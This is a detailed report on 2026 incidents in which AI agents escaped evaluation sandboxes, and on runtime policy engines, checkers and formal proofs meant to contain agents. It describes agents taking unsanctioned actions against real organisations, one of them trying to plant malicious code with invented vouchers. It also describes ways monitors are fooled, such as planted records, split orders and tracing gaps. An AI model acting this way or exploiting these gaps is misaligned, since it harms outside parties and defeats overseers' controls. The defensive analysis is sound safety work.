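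The sandbox was also the only one of OpenAI's main defences in use. The company had filters and automatic reviewers for its products, and monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it ran none of them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this behaviour. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and the people who saw the activity in May did not set off an adequate response.

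OpenAI's changes cover three kinds of requirement: blocks, monitoring and procedures. OpenAI is separating its systems so that one compromised component cannot open a route to the internet by itself. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It has also written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

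Under one of these rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This depends on a person responding. Software could enforce a slightly different rule that stops a run after 30 minutes unless someone has cleared the alert. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

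The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in late July. It had given seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, and had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which leaves one among the other six models' 79 runs.

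| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The attack failed because the project's maintainers must approve every change, and they refused this one. AISI has found no resulting harm. The agent's actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert.

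AISI ran no comparison with safeguards on, so its results do not show how much enforcement would lower the 8 per cent rate. Because it changed two conditions at once, the figures also cannot separate the effect of internet access from that of the missing classifiers. The runs were not fully independent, since some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended scope.

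A proper trial would randomly assign the same models and tasks to four conditions, with internet access on or off and classifiers on or off. If the runs were independent, detecting a fall from 8 to 4 per cent would take roughly 550 runs in each group being compared, by the usual statistical standards. A complete network block should reduce the rate of harmful online actions to zero unless it fails, so it would be more useful to measure how often agents get past the block and how much legitimate work it prevents. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools.

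Anthropic later ran controlled experiments on the software-project case, testing persuasion rather than enforcement. Radar Digital reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of reconstructions of the original run. When researchers inserted remarks about harm to real people into its earlier reasoning, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped unprompted in 2 per cent of cases, and in only 5 per cent when told that the developers were real and the approach was wrong. Newer models began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of attempts. Warnings therefore seem to work far better before an attack than during one, but 13 per cent is still much too high for a company that needs to prevent the action every time.

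OpenAI came closer to comparing safeguards in a test it built after its incident. The tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. This is encouraging, but the result reflects several measures combined, and part of the effect comes from instructions that the model could disregard.

### The October incident practices

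On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The practices are narrower than the six-agency guidance from May, which covers agents in ordinary use. The table sorts the practices by what each mainly calls for, with examples from National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

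| Practice | Main kind of requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Blocking | Network access only to listed destinations |
| 2. Organisational readiness | Documentary | Risk assessment that leaders accept before a run starts |
| 3. Watching for unexpected activity | Monitoring | Decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundary |
| 4. Checking the monitors | Testing | Simulated attacks on the monitors |
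| 5. Evidence | Monitoring | Time-stamped logs that resist tampering |
| 6. Shutdown | Blocking, for later actions only | Automatic shutdown of the affected run |
| 7. Containment before restart | Testing | Replay of the incident against the new controls |
| 8. Affected parties | Documentary | Notice to organisations whose systems the agent used |
| 9. Government | Documentary | Reports of incidents and near misses |
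| 10. The public | Documentary | Early publication of details where appropriate |

Only the first practice could prevent the first harmful action. A strict list of permitted destinations would have stopped all three of Anthropic's incidents if somebody had confirmed that it worked. OpenAI already had a barrier, so the more relevant advice is to expect agents to find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them.

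The seventh practice is even more relevant to OpenAI's case. OpenAI repaired its shared service in early July and restarted the evaluations, and the agents immediately got back on the internet. If it had first replayed the agents' actions from May and June against the rebuilt service, it might have found that the repair was incomplete. Although such a test doesn't block anything itself, it can stop an organisation from restarting a system whose block doesn't work.

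The practices also define an "SI control incident", in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Anthropic and Microsoft had told NIST in the spring that existing definitions did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, and the new definition largely does. It leaves out actions that an attacker prompted, so a purchasing agent that pays a fraudster because of instructions hidden in an invoice would not count. Anthropic's own incidents are hard to classify because the company had instructed its models to attack a target, though not a real one. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

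### Safety cases, the White House accord and Illinois's audit law

OpenAI proposed in September that a safety case should precede each frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The proposal requires a document, though the evidence in it can include tests or proofs. The requirement blocks the whole run only if the run cannot start until someone with the power to refuse has accepted the argument.

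A safety case is valuable because it makes people write down their assumptions. A case for OpenAI's July evaluation would have had to claim that the agents could not reach the internet and then address every service they could reach. A reviewer might have asked why anyone trusted the shared service. But a case required only before training would not have covered Anthropic's incidents, which occurred while the company was evaluating models it had already trained.

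The voluntary White House accord, also from September, covers internal controls and outside auditors. "Internal controls" can mean software that refuses an action, but also a sign-off form or a committee, so a company could honour the accord with documents alone. Illinois's audit law gives outside scrutiny legal force, but an audit is still essentially a documentary requirement because it produces a report on a company's controls, and its value depends on what the auditor does. Before April, an auditor would have found the fault at Anthropic by trying to open an outside web page from a test machine, but not by reading the prompt, which clearly stated that the models were offline.

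METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR's agreement with Anthropic, which initially runs for eight weeks, is broader because it includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

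### Detection, notification and responsibility

Documentation helped reveal failures in these cases that no block could have revealed. Anthropic found its incidents because it had kept transcripts and decided to search them. A missing block raises no alarm, so only a duty to look for failures would have revealed the open connection. If Anthropic had searched its transcripts every month, it could have found the April breach by May.

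Blocking an agent's action also does not show a victim what happened. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. In one incident, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, which would leave a victim six days to save the evidence. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, but that interest does not affect the six-day calculation.

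Notification deadlines address only part of the delay. According to The Vanguard USA, a bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after it identified the incidents, so it would roughly have met a 72-hour deadline that started at discovery. Such a deadline would not have covered the months between the first breach and its discovery.

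Responsibility was unclear in all three cases. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had made sure that the machines were offline, and a contract that named the company responsible for checking might have prevented the misunderstanding. At OpenAI, the team that saw the first signs and the leaders who handled the July outage did not have the same information. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and was slow to reconsider as models improved. Its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and a network filter can enforce what they decide.

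In November, NIST addressed some of these problems in a report on a workshop it had held in May, before the incidents became public. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants wanted contracts to cover incident notification and vendors' responsibilities more firmly. They also warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that holds credentials for many services. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and may add a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Participants expected some agent failures to unfold faster than people can respond. If they are right, even an improved written procedure would need an automatic shutdown to carry it out.

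## Software that checks an agent's actions before they run

A policy engine compares each tool call with written rules before the call runs, whereas an automatic shutdown limits the damage after an agent has started to do something wrong. In tests published in 2026, such checks caught most harmful calls, but they also held up legitimate work, and agents often failed to finish a task properly after a call was refused.

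### How a policy engine handles an order

Suppose a buyer asks the purchasing agent for a replacement pump, and the agent decides to order one for EUR 3,000. The order goes through five steps:

1. The model proposes a tool call, which names the tool ("create order") and gives its arguments (the vendor, the item and the amount).
2. An interceptor, a piece of code between the model and the tool, holds the call. It collects what the rules need, such as which agent is acting, for whom, and what the agent has already ordered.
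3. The policy engine applies the rules to this information and returns a decision.
4. The surrounding program enforces the decision by running the tool, refusing the call or holding it until a person answers.
5. The program records the call, the decision and the information behind it.

The engine only returns an answer, so the rules can't stop an order if the surrounding program ignores a "deny" or sends the order by a route that has no interceptor. This is also why a reference monitor must always be invoked.

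The Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open specification with accompanying software, standardises these steps so that a company can write its rules once and apply them to agents built with different tools. Its developer, Microsoft, argues that each of the usual methods has a weakness. Instructions in a prompt sit in the same stream of text as content that an attacker may control. Rules written into an application's code are hard to audit or reuse. Classifiers often examine text in isolation, without information about which tool is about to run. General policy engines check permissions reliably, but they have no model of how an agent works, so someone must still decide when to consult them and what information to send.

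ACS defines eight points at which a program can consult the rules: when the agent starts up and shuts down, when it receives input, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, and before the final output. At each point, ACS assembles a standard input. For an order, this would include the call's arguments, details of the tool, a "snapshot" of the wider context, and any findings from classifiers or other AI models. The possible decisions are allow, warn, deny and escalate. "Deny" blocks the order, and so does "escalate" if the order waits for the answer, but "warn" presumably does not.

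Microsoft's worked example is an email agent that must not write to people outside the company. Just before the email tool runs, a rule checks the recipient's address and returns "deny" if it is outside the company. Programs in two different programming languages load the same rules file and return the same decision. ACS also specifies that an error in the rules, the evidence or the decision blocks the action.

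Under the specification, the surrounding program has to consult ACS at the right points, supply accurate context and carry out the decision. ACS evaluates each call separately, so if a rule depends on earlier calls or approvals, the program must keep that history and include it in the snapshot.

### Two orders of EUR 3,000

The rule that a person must approve purchases above EUR 5,000 shows most clearly why the policy engine needs a history of the agent's actions. Suppose the buyer needs two pumps at EUR 3,000 each. The engine holds a single order for EUR 6,000 for approval. But if the agent places two orders and the engine checks each one alone, both go through. The agent may do this without trying to evade the rule, for example by ordering each pump when the buyer asks for it.

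Let *T* be the running total of what the agent has ordered without approval in the past 30 days, and *a* the amount of the new order. The rule holds the order if *T* + *a* > 5,000. For the first pump, 0 + 3,000 = 3,000, so the order goes out. For the second, 3,000 + 3,000 = 6,000, so the rule holds the order until a person approves it.

This version still depends on several choices that the procurement policy probably doesn't cover. The 30-day period is arbitrary. A shorter one lets the agent split a purchase by waiting, while a longer one adds up unrelated purchases. If the company keeps a separate total for each vendor, the agent can buy the second pump elsewhere. If it keeps one total for all vendors, a busy agent might reach EUR 5,000 within days and then need approval even for a box of screws.

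If the program updates *T* only when the supplier confirms an order, two orders placed at the same moment are both checked against a total of zero. The program therefore has to reserve the money as soon as it allows the first order. The agent must also be unable to change *T*.

### Fixed rules and AI checkers

The running-total rule is deterministic. An AI checker instead reads the proposed call and the history and judges whether the call is safe. It can react to things no rule covers, such as an invoice with an oddly worded request to change the payment details, but the same invoice may mislead it.

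Many systems combine fixed rules with an AI model's judgment. In ACS, a model's finding can be part of the input to a fixed rule, such as "hold the order if the fraud score exceeds 0.8". Although the rule is deterministic, the model's score can vary, so the same order may pass on one day and be held on another. *HASTE* (2026) describes automatically generated controls that consistently combined written guidance for the model with checks in program code. Some of these checks allow a sensitive action only when the system's own records, and not just a user's claim, support the details.

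Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) make a direct comparison in *POLICYGUIDE*, testing agents on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. In 26 tasks, the agent had to make a change that the airline's policy permits, and in the other 24 it had to refuse one that the policy forbids. They ran each task four times.

| Checker | Permitted changes made correctly | Forbidden changes refused correctly | Permitted changes made correctly in all four runs |
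|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 86.5% | 19.2% |
| Fixed code (ToolGuard) | 21.2% | 96.9% | 19.2% |
| AI model (PolicyGuard) | 44.2% | 100% | 19.2% |

The fixed code halved the rate of correct changes, while the AI checker improved refusals without lowering that rate. But the last column is the same for all three setups, at five of 26 tasks. With the fixed code, the agent mostly either completed a task every time or failed it every time. Without a checker, it succeeded more often, but its results varied more between attempts at the same task.

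The comparison covers only one set of fixed checks, and the poor result may come from how ToolGuard turned the airline's policy into code. A badly translated rule refuses the same legitimate request every time. Translating rules into formal language is a known weakness. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of AI translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the original meaning.

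### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when unsafe calls are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls in a month, 10 of them unsafe. The checker catches 95 per cent of the unsafe calls and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

- Unsafe calls blocked: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- Legitimate calls blocked: 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9

The company blocks about 100 legitimate calls to stop 9 or 10 unsafe ones. A person reviewing the blocked calls could approve all of them without reading any and be right 91 per cent of the time.

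Published error rates are higher than 1 per cent. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes TS-Guard, an AI checker trained to judge each tool call before it runs. On steps from AgentDojo, a test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, TS-Guard caught 89 per cent of the unsafe steps. Its accuracy score implies that it flagged about 7 per cent of the safe ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model used as a checker, caught every unsafe step but flagged about 62 per cent of the safe ones.

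In that test, 29 per cent of the steps were unsafe, so about 83 per cent of TS-Guard's alarms were correct. With the same error rates, the imaginary company would block about 740 legitimate calls to stop nine unsafe ones, and only about 1 per cent of alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate is probably lower in ordinary work, because Mou and colleagues found that hidden instructions in the history make many checkers flag harmless steps too. But the rate also varies widely between tests. TS-Guard flagged about 4 per cent of safe steps in one of the other two test sets and about 46 per cent in the other, which concentrates on malicious user requests. A supplier's overall accuracy figure will therefore not predict a company's false alarms, so the company needs to measure them on its own agents' calls.

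A fixed rule avoids this problem when it tests an exact condition. For example, a check that a vendor is on the approved list produces a false alarm only if the list or the vendor's ID is wrong. Fixed rules that approximate a vaguer judgment, such as "payments are risky", can do as badly as an AI checker.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Researchers usually test runtime checks on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct outcomes. None of the main benchmarks closely resembles a company's daily work.

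| Benchmark | Contents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, with instructions hidden in what the agent reads | Any chance for the user to approve a step; the time of each call |
| STAC | 483 attacks made up of tool calls that look harmless one at a time | Harmless runs, so it gives no false-alarm rate; the time of each call |
| TS-Bench (from *ToolSafe*) | Single steps labelled safe, controversial or unsafe | Realistic proportions, since 29 to 72 per cent of steps in its three test sets are controversial or unsafe |
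| τ-bench | Airline and retail service under a written policy, with simulated customers | Labelled attacks |
| τ²-bench | A successor that adds telecom support | The order of the agent's steps, since the score depends on the outcome |

AgentDojo's most serious gap for testing an approval gate is that it includes no user approvals. The user gives one instruction at the start and says nothing more, so a rule that requires approval can never be satisfied.

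### Rules about what happened earlier

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested rules written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. One of their rules is

□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ⧫ approved(*a*)).

The square means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some earlier moment", so the rule requires that every destructive action *a* was approved beforehand. Four similar rules cover payments, sending data outside, switching off protections, and changing devices or settings. The team fed recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC into MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, without running any agents.

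The five rules flagged 71.8 per cent of the STAC attacks and 70.1 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of AgentDojo's harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4 per cent of the successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of the harmless runs. AgentDojo contains no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" prohibits every payment. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same results, and they recommend using the general rules to choose which runs a person should review, not for blocking.

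A second program, whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks as MonPoly, so the errors do not come from the monitoring software. The proof shows that the software applies a rule correctly, but it does not make the rule more precise.

More specific rules did better. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run it pays a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions, and in the attacked run it pays an account that appears only in an email. A rule that checks only for a payment cannot distinguish the two runs, but a rule that flags payments to unknown accounts can. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule reduced false alarms in banking from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79.2 to 70 per cent. That comparison used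 only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 runs pooled from many models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

An attacker can fool a rule that relies on history by planting a false entry in the record it reads. The researchers added one line to the text, formatted like an account record and naming the attacker's account. The rule then treated the attacker as a known payee in 94 per cent of the banking runs it had previously flagged. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99 per cent. The researchers fixed both rules by accepting a name or account only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line then never worked, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who can forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it could still get past the rule.

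In runs without the planted line, the weak and repaired rules gave identical results, so an auditor who tested only normal operation could not tell which one a company had installed. A testing requirement for such rules should therefore include attempts to corrupt the record.

The logic can also express time limits. One rule flags the third use of a device within a rolling six-hour window. The EUR 5,000 rule has the same form but adds up money instead of counting uses. The researchers had to write their own logs to test these rules, because the attack benchmarks have no timestamps.

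### After the refusal

Replaying old runs cannot show what an agent would do after a refusal, so Mou and colleagues used live agents to compare two responses to an alarm. One ended the task, and the other, TS-Flow, returned TS-Guard's explanation to the agent and let it continue.

| GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.2% | 26.9% |
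| End the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Explain and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Ending the task and giving the agent an explanation both stopped nearly all attacks, but only the explanation made the agent more useful, apparently because the agent returned to the user's task instead of following the attacker's. The comparison is imperfect because the version that ended tasks also had an extra input filter. The benefit also depends on the agent. With a smaller model, task completion stayed at about 43 per cent when the agent received an explanation and fell to 36 per cent when tasks were ended.

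In another test with the smaller model, giving the agent the full analysis instead of only a safety rating reduced the attack success rate from 26 per cent to 7 per cent. The attacks in these tests came from existing benchmarks that were not designed to fool TS-Guard, so the results do not show how well it would work against attackers who adapt to it.

PolicyGuide, a system by Kang and colleagues, intervenes even earlier. It turns a written policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and asking for consent. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second AI model works out how far the request has progressed, finds the first incomplete step and tells the agent to do it.

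A task counted as reliably solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. Across the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the average share of tasks reliably solved rose from 42 to 62 per cent. Most of the gain came from telecom, where it rose from 19 to 61 per cent. Telecom support involves long sequences of diagnosis and repair, so knowing the next step helps most there. The improvement in retail was not statistically significant.

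Because τ²-bench ignores the order of steps, two of the researchers wrote separate rules for the telecom procedures and audited the runs. With PolicyGuide, 56.2 per cent of runs reached the right result and followed the procedure, compared with 17.5 per cent without any checker and 13.1 per cent with PolicyGuard, which examines only calls that change something.

Kang and colleagues explain the difference by proving that even a perfect checker can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if the system consults the checker before every step at which the agent could first go wrong. If the procurement policy requires three quotes before the agent negotiates with any supplier, a check attached only to the ordering tool comes too late, because the agent may already have promised the business to a supplier.

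However, PolicyGuide intercepts an unauthorised change only once, then lets further attempts through until the customer's next message, so an agent that immediately tries again succeeds. If the second model fails, the agent continues unchecked. Kang and colleagues say that PolicyGuide should not be the only control on high-stakes actions. For the purchasing agent, it could reduce the number of bad orders that reach the policy engine, but it could not replace the engine.

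### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging result. It tested two fairly small models (about 9 billion and 20 billion parameters) on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. In one version, tool calls ran immediately. In another, the same model also planned each step, checked each proposed call against the policy, and rejected any that broke it. The agent could then revise its proposal.

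In the best case, the checker intercepted 94 per cent of the proposals that broke the policy, but the agents almost never completed a task without breaking a rule. The checked version also processed two to nearly three times as much text. This extra processing is the "tax" in the paper's title.

| Model and tasks | Completed, without → with checker | Completed without a violation, without → with checker | Text processed, relative to no checker |
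|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| 20 billion, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| 9 billion, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| 9 billion, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The agents were poor at the tasks with or without the checker, so the table does not support the common interpretation that blocking made them useless. They completed about as many tasks with the checker as without it, and almost none safely in either case. Low recovery after a refusal is also weak evidence for that interpretation. The agents completed 18.7 per cent of tasks when the checker had rejected a call and nothing else had gone wrong, compared with 21.3 per cent when there had been no rejections or errors.

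The high interception rate is also hard to reconcile with how few tasks were completed safely. With the checker, the larger model completed 21.5 per cent of retail tasks, but only 0.6 per cent of tasks were completed without a violation getting through. The 94 per cent figure probably does not cover every kind of violation in the final count. Most retail violations were invented identifiers. In one run without the checker, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system gave it access to an account. Sah and colleagues say that checkers that only read text struggle to tell whether an identifier is genuine.

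They propose a fixed rule that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. They did not test it, but Kekatos and colleagues' repaired payee rule works in much the same way and succeeded on recorded runs. In the procurement example, the policy engine would refuse an order unless the vendor's ID came from a directory lookup.

The checker in this study was also unusually lenient, because the agent's last proposal ran anyway after three rejections. This happened in only 28 of 1,980 checked runs, so it barely affected the results. It matters more that the agent and its checker were the same small model, and that nobody has repeated the study. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low, the bottom grade on their scale. They attribute the result to agents finding other unsafe routes, which goes further than the original data on invented identifiers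 and failed revisions. The study does establish that a high rate of blocked calls is a poor measure of safety on its own. A standard that calls for test results should also call for the number of tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule.

### Safety as a runtime contract

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that the software around the model should enforce safety, because training only makes a model tend to behave safely. Under their contract, the software blocks dangerous actions and accepts a task as finished only when there is evidence independent of the model's own report. If the purchasing agent reports that it has placed an approved order, the software looks up both the order and the approval in the ordering system. Only two of the 12 agent systems and test programs they examined documented a check of this kind.

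Their main evidence for blocking is a survey of 52 incidents. They judge that working controls would have fully prevented 40 of them and reduced the harm in 11. They made these judgments knowing how each incident unfolded, so the survey shows that suitable controls are easy to name afterwards, but not that a company would have installed the right ones beforehand.

One objection is that rules lack context. In Microsoft's example, an agent can safely use a messaging credential to post meeting notes until it has read a confidential document. A rule can handle that case if the program tracks what the agent has read, but it cannot handle harm that lies in the meaning of a text. When Kekatos and colleagues applied their five general rules to R-Judge, a set of agent records that includes privacy leaks and unsafe advice, the rules flagged 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the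 safe ones. Ng and colleagues reply that the contract covers only effects, such as sending a message, and that a person should approve any effect for which nobody can write a checkable standard. That is reasonable for an occasional contract, but an agent that writes to suppliers all day would produce the stream of approval requests NIST warns about.

Another objection is that checks make agents less useful. Ng and colleagues think the main burden is the one-off work of defining what evidence each task needs. This seems too optimistic, because every study that measured false alarms found them, and rules need revising as policies change. ToolSafe shows that a check can also make an agent more useful when the agent is under attack and receives a good explanation. Whether a given rate of false alarms is acceptable also depends on the action. Holding 100 legitimate payments for an hour may be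 justified if it stops nine fraudulent ones, but holding 100 catalogue searches to stop nine unnecessary ones would not be.

The objection about misplaced trust is the hardest to answer. Ng and colleagues claim that when an agent games a formal rule, the violations are observable and engineers can fix them within hours. The two EUR 3,000 orders are a counterexample. Both comply with the rule on single orders, so the log shows two correct decisions and no violation. The planted account record also leaves no violation in the log, because the monitor records a payment to a known payee. In both cases the software works as written, so someone has to compare the log with what the company wanted to find the problem.

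## Agent components with mathematical proofs

A proof about an agent usually covers one component and assumes the others work correctly. A claim that an agent is "formally verified" therefore means little unless the vendor specifies which component the proof covers.

### The model, the engine, the rules and the plan

An engineer might try to verify the AI model that proposes actions, the engine that applies the rules, the rules themselves, or the plan for a single task. Progress has been very uneven across the four.

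None of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed proves that a language model will obey a rule, although their review excluded work on neural networks unrelated to agents. Such a proof is difficult partly because it is hard to decide what to prove: "is never misled by a forged invoice" has no exact definition. Researchers usually assume that the model may propose anything, and prove properties of the software around it.

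Proving properties of an engine is much easier. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes an engine for programming agents and proves, for example, that adding a permissive rule can never cancel another rule's refusal. This holds for any set of rules, good or bad.

A proof about a policy's rules shows that the policy achieves a stated goal. Sistla and colleagues prove that a policy of 24 rules achieves seven such goals. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has an AI model write a policy as a short program, then uses a verifier to check the program against formal conditions.

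A plan has an even narrower scope, because it applies to a single task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies the agent's plan before the agent calls any tool. Engineers can also check a fixed workflow once, before anyone uses it. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a program that checked 18 agent workflows and found that 55 per cent failed a policy on human approval. It checks workflows of up to 5,000 steps in less than a second, but it can't check a plan that the agent creates while working.

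### A proof about the spending limit

The rule on unapproved spending is simple enough to prove on paper. Let *s* be the total of the orders that the agent has placed without approval, starting at 0, and let *a* be the amount of the next order. The engine does one of two things:

- If *s* + *a* ≤ 5,000, it lets the order go out without approval and changes the total to *s* + *a*.
- Otherwise, it holds the order for a person and leaves *s* unchanged. If the person approves the order, it does not count towards *s*.

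The claim is that *s* never exceeds 5,000. The proof uses induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the start and that no single step can make it false.

**Start.** At the beginning *s* = 0, which is below 5,000.

**Step.** Suppose that *s* ≤ 5,000 before an order arrives. If the engine lets the order go out, the new total is *s* + *a*, which the engine has just checked is at most 5,000. If the engine holds the order, the total is still *s*. In both cases, the claim is still true after the order.

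The claim holds at the start, so it holds after one order, therefore after two, and so on for any number of orders of any size. After the two pump orders, *s* is 3,000, so the agent could still spend EUR 2,000 without a person's approval, and after that every order would need it.

Small changes to the rule can require a new proof. If orders drop out of the total after 30 days, the proof needs a third case for when an old order expires. It also requires that amounts are never negative, because removing a negative amount would raise the total, possibly above the limit.

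### How the guarantee can fail while the theorem holds

The theorem is about the number *s* in the engine's memory. To conclude anything about the company's money, one has to assume the following:

- Every order passes through the engine. If the agent can buy from a supplier's website, it can spend money without changing *s*.
- The engine reads each amount correctly.
- Nothing else can change *s*. If the total returns to zero whenever the engine restarts, an agent that can restart it gains another EUR 5,000 each time.
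- The engine deals with one order at a time. Otherwise it may check two simultaneous orders against the same old total.

Suppose a German supplier prices a pump at "4.900", meaning four thousand nine hundred euros, and the software that reads the order treats the dot as a decimal point. The engine adds only 4.90 to *s*, so the agent can place 1,020 such orders before the engine holds one. By then *s* is 4,998, and the company has spent EUR 4,998,000 without anyone's approval. The theorem is still true because *s* never exceeded 5,000, so rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem. A test order from a German supplier might.

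An engineer can bring some of these assumptions into the proof by describing more of the system. For example, the proof could cover two simultaneous orders and a lock that makes the second wait for the first, but it would then depend on the database implementing the lock correctly. Other assumptions concern the company's network and passwords, so the company has to support them with inspections and tests. An auditor who receives a proof should ask for its list of assumptions and separate evidence for each.

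### Tether: proofs about an engine and its policy

An agent's action is fairly easy to interpret when the tool call has a field for the amount. A programming agent's actions are much harder to interpret, because a one-line command can run a script that copies files and contacts other computers. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the requests that the command makes to the operating system, and holds any outgoing network traffic. It uses these records to identify which of 11 kinds of action took place, such as reading, copying or uploading. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic; otherwise it discards both.

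Each file has a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", which carries over when its data moves to another file. In one example, the agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report now has the inventory's label. A rule based only on the command could not distinguish the two uploads.

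Sistla and colleagues wrote the engine's rules of operation and their proofs in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks proofs. Besides the result on refusals, they prove that no other rule can bypass a policy marked as required, that listing the rules in a different order makes no difference, and that a refused action leaves all labels unchanged.

The seven proofs about the policy follow the same pattern as the spending proof, with labels in place of *s*. One shows that data marked "secret" never enters the text the model reads if none was there at the start. Another shows that once the agent has read sensitive or untrusted data, it can no longer obtain administrator rights. Each result holds for every sequence of permitted actions, however long.

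An AI model writes these proofs, and it doesn't need to be reliable because Lean rejects incorrect ones. If the model can't find a proof, it looks for a sequence of actions that breaks the goal, which shows the policy's author what to repair. AI is also making proofs easier to produce elsewhere. Dantas and colleagues report that a system called DafnyPro produced correct proofs for 86 per cent of the problems in one benchmark.

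The proofs assume that Tether correctly identifies what each command did. No proof covers that part, so Sistla and colleagues tested it with randomly generated chains of file operations, and then with an AI agent told to defeat the monitor. At first 40 per cent of the agent's attacks succeeded, but after repairs none did. The early failures came from gaps in the tracing, such as overlooking hard links, which give one file a second name. A valid proof about the policy would not have stopped those attacks, just as the spending theorem still holds when the price is misread.

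For the main experiment, the researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of system administration and software work. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which an AI model reviews commands before they run.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
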